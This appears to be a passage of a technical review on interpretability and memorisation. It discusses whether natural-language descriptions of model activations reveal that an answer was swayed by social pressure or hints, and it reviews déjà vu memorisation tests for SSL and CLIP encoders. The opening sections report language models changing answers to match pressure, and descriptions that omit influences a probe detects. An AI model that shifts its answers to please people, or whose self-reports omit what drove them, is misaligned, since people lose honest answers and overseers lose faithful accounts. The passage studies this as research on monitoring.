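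### Whether pressure changed an answer

Sood found a similar gap in an audit from the same month, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. Sood asked two models opinion questions with and without pressure towards a particular answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the one the pressure favoured. Sood then tried to identify swayed answers with a simple word-based classifier on the descriptions and with a linear probe on the same activations.

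For claims about what most people chose, the probe on Qwen's activations had an AUC of 0.859, and the classifier on the descriptions had 0.577, where 0.5 is chance. Knowing only the model's answer would have given 0.579, so the descriptions added nothing measurable beyond that answer, which the classifier could identify from them almost perfectly. The probe also did better on the other two datasets tested, but by less than 0.1.

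The probe had an advantage because Sood trained it for this question, while the verbalizer's descriptions could mention only some of what the activation represents. The classifier also counted only words and word pairs, so it could have missed a meaning that a careful reader would notice. The result is still good evidence that a description can omit something that is easy to read from the activation.

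Sood suggests that the verbalizer omitted this information because training didn't reward including it. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one. This is weak evidence, since reconstruction scores can fail to reflect even information that is present.

In October 2026, Denamganaï reported the same gap for hints in multiple-choice questions. A linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

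Longer training may not close such gaps. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, performance on a similar hint test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. Performance on two other tests, one on mathematical methods and one on the period of a book, declined later in training although reconstruction kept improving, so a better FVE can come with a less useful description.

### Controls for a text readout

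If a description claims that the user is a native Russian speaker, a researcher can check whether the activation contributed anything by giving the same language model only the conversation and asking it about the user. She should also verbalize activations from unrelated conversations and count how often Russian comes up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related check on five conversations in which Opus 4.6 had switched languages. The descriptions frequently mentioned the language the model later used, but hardly ever any other foreign language.

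A separate test should establish whether the verbalizer's output reflects what the target has learned or what the verbalizer itself has learned. The researcher should use some facts that only the target has learned and others that only the verbalizer has learned, as Li and colleagues did.

To test the specific claim, she can change "Russian" to "Polish" and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse, using a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. She should make the same kind of change to a fact she knows the activation contains. If the test doesn't detect that fact, then failing to detect "Russian" doesn't show that the activation lacks it. If the descriptions never mention the user's language, she should train a linear probe for it before concluding that the activation lacks it.

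A language model used to grade the descriptions should be tested too. Sood tested one by adding a telltale word to every description of a swayed answer and to none of the others, then showing the grader pairs of descriptions and asking which came from a swayed answer. The grader chose correctly in only 43% of pairs for one model and 70.5% for the other, so Sood did not use it for the main results.

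The most convincing check works without the verbalizer. In one of the language-switching conversations, the prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

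## Testing for memorised training images with both readouts

Suppose a researcher crops the swan photograph so that only water remains, and the crop's embedding still reveals a swan. That information must come from the encoder's training. The encoder may have learned from many pictures that swans are often found on water, or it may have memorised this particular photograph.

In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) designed a test to tell these explanations apart. It uses retrieval to identify the missing object and a generative decoder to produce an image of it. They define an encoder as showing "déjà vu memorization" if part of a training image reveals something about the rest that correlations in the data can't explain.

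### The comparison encoder

The test has five steps:

1. Split ImageNet's training images into three sets, A, B and X. Train one encoder on A and another on B in the same way. Neither encoder trains on X, which contains 500,000 labelled images.
2. Take an image from A in which people have drawn a box around each labelled object, and cut out the largest background crop that touches no box. Skip the image if this crop is smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.
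3. Embed the crop with the encoder trained on A, using the projector's output. Find its 100 nearest neighbours in X by Euclidean distance and let them vote on the label.
4. Repeat the search with the encoder trained on B, which has never seen the image.
5. Swap the roles of A and B, and average the two sets of results.

Step 4 uses the comparison encoder. If a crop shows a basketball player, either encoder may lead to the label "basketball" because players and basketballs often appear together. Subtracting the comparison encoder's accuracy removes the effect of such correlations. Meehan and colleagues divided the tested images between A and B, so if encoders consistently do better on the images they were trained on, that training is most likely the reason.

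Near-duplicates can still affect the result. If B contained another shot of the same swan on the same lake, the comparison encoder would have trained on almost the same picture, so the test could miss the memorisation. A near-duplicate in X would do less harm, because it would help both encoders.

### How much the encoders memorised

The most detailed results are for VICReg, a joint-embedding method. Meehan and colleagues ranked the crops by how strongly the 100 neighbours agreed on a label. For the 1% with the strongest agreement, the encoder trained on the images led to the correct label nearly 95% of the time. Some of this accuracy may be due to correlation, because the figure doesn't subtract the comparison encoder's accuracy.

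The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the encoders when each labels the 20% of crops on which its own neighbours agree most. For VICReg trained on 300,000 images, the score rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 epochs (passes through the training data) to over 30 after 1,000. Meehan and colleagues chose 20% because the gap for VICReg was close to its largest at that level, so the average effect over all crops is smaller.

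To estimate how many images the encoder had memorised, Meehan and colleagues compared the two encoders image by image. After 1,000 epochs, more than 15% of the images got the correct label only from the encoder that had trained on them. Fewer than 5% got it only from the comparison encoder, a result they attribute to chance. Assuming that chance explains equally many of the images labelled correctly only by the first encoder, they conclude that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set.

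The subtraction does give a lower bound. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which training on image $i$ raises the probability of naming its object. The difference between the two shares estimates the average $\delta_i$, so that average is about 0.10 or more. Since no $\delta_i$ can exceed 1, $\delta_i$ must be positive for at least 10% of the images. The true share could be 20% if training on each of those images raised the probability by only 0.5.

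The result is weaker evidence about any single image. If chance accounts for 5 of every 15 apparent cases, a third of the images that look memorised may not be. The test also misses memorised images whose background is enough to identify the object, because the comparison encoder then identifies it too. For example, if swans were the only birds on water in ImageNet, the test would miss most memorised images of swans on water.

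### What the linear probe missed

A common sign of overfitting is a linear probe that does much better on training images than on new ones. This gap did not rise and fall with the déjà vu score. Between 250 and 1,000 epochs, the score tripled while the gap changed by only a few points. When Meehan and colleagues increased the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images, the gap shrank by more than half but the score stayed almost the same.

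One likely reason is that the probe is given whole pictures with the swan visible, so it can label them correctly even if the encoder hasn't memorised which swan goes with which patch of water. The gap also includes the probe's own overfitting, which decreases with more labelled examples even if the encoder memorises just as much.

Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to the déjà vu score. SimCLR scored 10.0, while VICReg and Barlow Twins both scored above 30, yet linear probes on all three backbones were 54% to 55% accurate on ImageNet. This comparison is not quite fair, because the déjà vu scores come from the projector, where probe accuracy was 44% for SimCLR and 34% and 40% for the other two. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only one setting of VICReg's loss, the weight given to the similarity between two views of an image. Increasing this weight greatly reduced the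 déjà vu score but hardly affected probe accuracy.

Memorisation, like accuracy, depends on the layer. In VICReg, most of the memorisation appeared in the last two layers of the projector, and at the backbone the two encoders were about equally good at naming the missing object. Discarding the projector may therefore remove most of the memorisation this test detects. This doesn't work for every method, because SimCLR's backbone showed about as much memorisation as its projector.

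### Pictures made from other photographs

Meehan and colleagues also produced pictures of the missing objects with RCDM, the diffusion decoder that Bordes and colleagues had built. Their best-known example starts from a patch of water in a training image and ends with a picture of a black swan, like the one in the original photograph. They call this a reconstruction, but the decoder never receives the crop's embedding. The picture comes about as follows:

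1. The encoder computes the crop's projector embedding.
2. A search finds the five images in X with the nearest projector embeddings.
3. The backbone embeddings of these five images are averaged, and RCDM turns the average into a picture.

The crop affects the decoded picture only by determining which five images the search returns. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose five images from 500,000, so the choice can carry at most 88 bits about the crop, while the original photograph's pixels take up about 1.2 million bits. The swan's feathers and pose in the decoded picture must therefore come mainly from other photographs and from what RCDM learned in its own training.

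The data-processing inequality implies that the decoded picture can't contain more information about the original photograph than the five neighbours do. The picture therefore adds no evidence to the retrieval result, and only makes it easier to see what the neighbours have in common. If the neighbours are black swans for the encoder trained on the photograph and assorted waterbirds for the comparison encoder, that difference is already evidence of memorisation.

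A more direct test would train a decoder on projector embeddings, as Bordes and colleagues did, and give it the crop's own embedding from each encoder. If the decoder produced a black swan only for the encoder that had trained on the photograph, the information would have to be in the crop's embedding. Decoding the crop's backbone embedding would probably not work for VICReg, because its backbone showed almost no memorisation.

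The black swan example also has a weak control, because Meehan and colleagues contrast it with a crop from a different photograph that the encoder had never seen. Their dam examples are better evidence, because each crop goes to both an encoder that trained on the image and a comparison encoder that did not. For one crop that showed only water, the first encoder's neighbours were all dams, while the comparison encoder's included sea turtles and submarines. For another crop, which showed part of a concrete structure, both encoders retrieved dams.

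In the most surprising example, the background crops came from four training images of badgers, two European and two American, which ImageNet puts in a single class. The crops showed no sign of a badger. The encoder trained on these images still retrieved badgers of the correct species for all four crops, and the comparison encoder did not. Crops of sky and water similarly led to aircraft carriers seen from the correct side.

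This suggests that the embedding can reveal details finer than any label in the dataset, which a label vote would never show. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Meehan and colleagues picked the four images by hand from the 40 with the strongest agreement among neighbours. The background might also indicate the species, since the two live on different continents. The comparison encoder is a poor control for this because it didn't retrieve badgers. A better control would be to search only among badgers with that encoder and check whether the nearest ones were of the correct species.

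### Recovering objects from a caption

The original test needs images with one main object and a separate background. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted it to CLIP, whose training images often contain many objects, by using the caption in place of the background crop. A caption such as "healthy fruits" doesn't list everything in the image, so a model that can recover the remaining objects from it may have memorised the pair.

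The test uses two CLIP models trained on separate sets of image-caption pairs. Each model embeds the caption of a training image and retrieves the nearest images from a public set that neither model was trained on. An object detector then lists the objects in the retrieved images. Precision is the share of these objects that also appear in the training image, and recall is the share of the training image's objects that also appear in the retrieved images.

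A dataset's precision score is the share of pairs for which the model trained on the pair has higher precision than the comparison model, minus the share for which the comparison model has higher precision. The recall score is calculated the same way. Without memorisation, both scores should be about zero. The 10% figure for VICReg came from the same kind of subtraction.

For models trained on 10 million pairs, the difference was 9.1% for precision and 9.2% for recall. Memorisation was very uneven. On the ten pairs whose captions lay closest to a public image, the model trained on them beat the comparison model by more than 0.3.

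Memorisation decreased as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Meehan and colleagues found almost no effect of size, but they tested only 100,000 to 500,000 images, so their result may not hold for much larger sets.

Hiding a random 30% of the words in each caption during training reduced the differences to 3.4% and 3.8%. It lowered CLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet pictures to class names only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Stopping training early also reduced memorisation, but it lowered accuracy more.

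Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, object that this test depends on an accurate object detector and on public images similar to the training data. Jayaraman and colleagues had already argued that the detector's errors affect both models equally. Such errors should not create a false difference between the models, although many of them could still hide a real one.

CLIPMem, the alternative score in *Captured by Captions*, needs neither a detector nor public images. It compares a model trained on a picture and its caption with one trained without that pair, and measures how much closer the first model places the two, relative to unrelated pictures and captions. When the researchers gave 500 of 5,000 pictures wrong captions, those pairs scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for the others. They also found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the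 image encoder, which fits the success of hiding words. *MultiMem* (2026) extends such scores to models that also process audio and video.

### Two scores that disagree

CLIPMem is based on an earlier score for image encoders, SSLMem, which Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*. It requires no labels. Let $f$ be an encoder trained on image $x$ and $g$ one trained without it, and let $x'$ and $x''$ be two randomly altered views of $x$. The score is

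$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x') - g(x'') \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x') - f(x'') \rVert ,$$

averaged over views and training runs. It is high if training on the image brings its views closer together. The results below use a version that ranges from −1 to 1.

SSLMem and the déjà vu test measure different things. An encoder might learn to place two crops of the swan photograph close together without placing the water near images of other swans. SSLMem would then be high, but the déjà vu test would not identify the swan from the water.

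The two scores rank masked autoencoders (MAE) in opposite ways:

| Encoder | SSLMem, CIFAR10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4% | 0.271 | 21.3% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 0.309 | 20.1% |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 0.311 | 20.6% |

MAE has the lowest SSLMem score and the highest déjà vu score on both datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that masking leads an MAE to form strong links between background and object, which the déjà vu test measures. MAE's SSLMem score could be low because its loss doesn't compare two views of an image.

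This explanation is plausible, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues describe MAE's déjà vu scores as "much higher", yet the differences are 0.7 to 2.2 points, and the standard deviations over three runs are as large as 1.5. The differences in SSLMem are also small compared with another error in the same experiments. Images that neither encoder had trained on should have an average SSLMem score of about zero, but for MAE on CIFAR10 the average was 0.10, while the gap between MAE and DINO on that dataset was 0.027.

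The déjà vu scores in the table may also not be comparable with the original ones. Meehan and colleagues found much more memorisation in VICReg than in DINO, but the table's scores for the two are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues describe the déjà vu method as checking whether a crop's neighbours agree on a label, and don't mention subtracting the comparison encoder's result. If they left out that step, their scores would include ordinary correlation. Differences in the layer or the length of training could also explain the discrepancy.

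The studies also reach different conclusions about whether memorisation is useful. Wang and colleagues removed the images with the highest SSLMem scores from the training data, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random images. They conclude that encoders need memorisation to generalise well. But the images with the highest scores tend to be unusual, so removing them also makes the training data less varied, which could lower accuracy by itself. The VICReg experiment shows that developers can reduce at least one form of memorisation with almost no loss of probe accuracy.

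### Tests without a second encoder

A comparison encoder is expensive to train, and for a published encoder it is often impossible because nobody outside the developer has the training data. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replace it with a simpler model that predicts the object directly from the background. They tried two kinds:

- an ordinary image classifier trained on background crops and the labels of the missing objects
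- a naive Bayes classifier, which uses a list of things detected in the crop, such as "stove" and "kitchen", and calculates which missing object most often occurs with them

Both reference models, an image classifier and a naive Bayes classifier, were trained on images outside the set under test. For VICReg and Barlow Twins, the image classifier gave déjà vu scores similar to those from a comparison encoder. When the naive Bayes classifier used more detected objects, it predicted the missing object better, which left less for memorisation to explain and lowered the score. A weak reference model can therefore make ordinary correlation look like memorisation.

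The controls gave similar totals but often disagreed on individual images. Pairs of reference models agreed on only about 40% of the images, and comparison encoders trained by different methods agreed no better. Whether an image counts as memorised therefore depends heavily on the control. A researcher who needs an answer about one image, for instance because it shows a person, should use several reference models and report how many fail to predict the object.

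The new test made it possible to examine published encoders. VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO encoders trained on all of ImageNet memorised less than the same kinds of encoder trained on 300,000 images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that larger training sets help encoders generalise. However, the neighbours also came from ImageNet, so the published encoders had trained on them, whereas in the original test neither encoder had seen them. This difference might raise or lower the score.

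For CLIP, the reference model is a text encoder that was not trained on the pictures. It finds the public captions most similar to the original caption and uses the objects in their pictures as its prediction for the original picture. For the picture of healthy fruits, the CLIP model trained on it recovered 39 of 44 objects and the text encoder recovered 12. With ten neighbours and the ten most likely objects, the difference in precision over the whole dataset was 7% with the text encoder as the reference, close to the 6% with a comparison model. With 100 neighbours and all objects, the differences were 19% and 5%. Using the text encoder takes less compute but can exaggerate memorisation considerably, so it is worth checking it against a comparison model on a smaller dataset first.

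*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) proposes two scores that need no labels. LayerMem applies SSLMem to each layer, so it still needs a second encoder. In a small SimCLR network, LayerMem rose from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.31 in the last. UnitMem needs only one encoder and measures how strongly a single unit responds to one training image in particular. Many units in self-supervised encoders had high UnitMem scores, whereas units in networks trained with labels tended to respond to whole classes.

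A strong response to one training image is weaker evidence of memorisation than a difference between two encoders, because the unit might respond just as strongly to an unusual image outside the training set. Measuring the unit's response to new images would provide a control without training another encoder.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) questions the use of a second model. It argues that comparing models trained with and without an example measures generalisation rather than memorisation, since the result depends on how well the model trained without the example can handle it from the rest of the data. It instead proposes giving each training image a random label and measuring how accurately a network predicts that label. Because the labels are random, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, nothing learned from other images can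 help.

The objection explains why the déjà vu test misses memorised images with predictable backgrounds. But random labels test how well a network can store an arbitrary fact about an image, while the déjà vu test checks whether part of a real photograph can be used to infer the rest. The déjà vu test is usually more relevant for someone worried about what an encoder reveals, though it still needs a control for what anyone could have guessed from the background.
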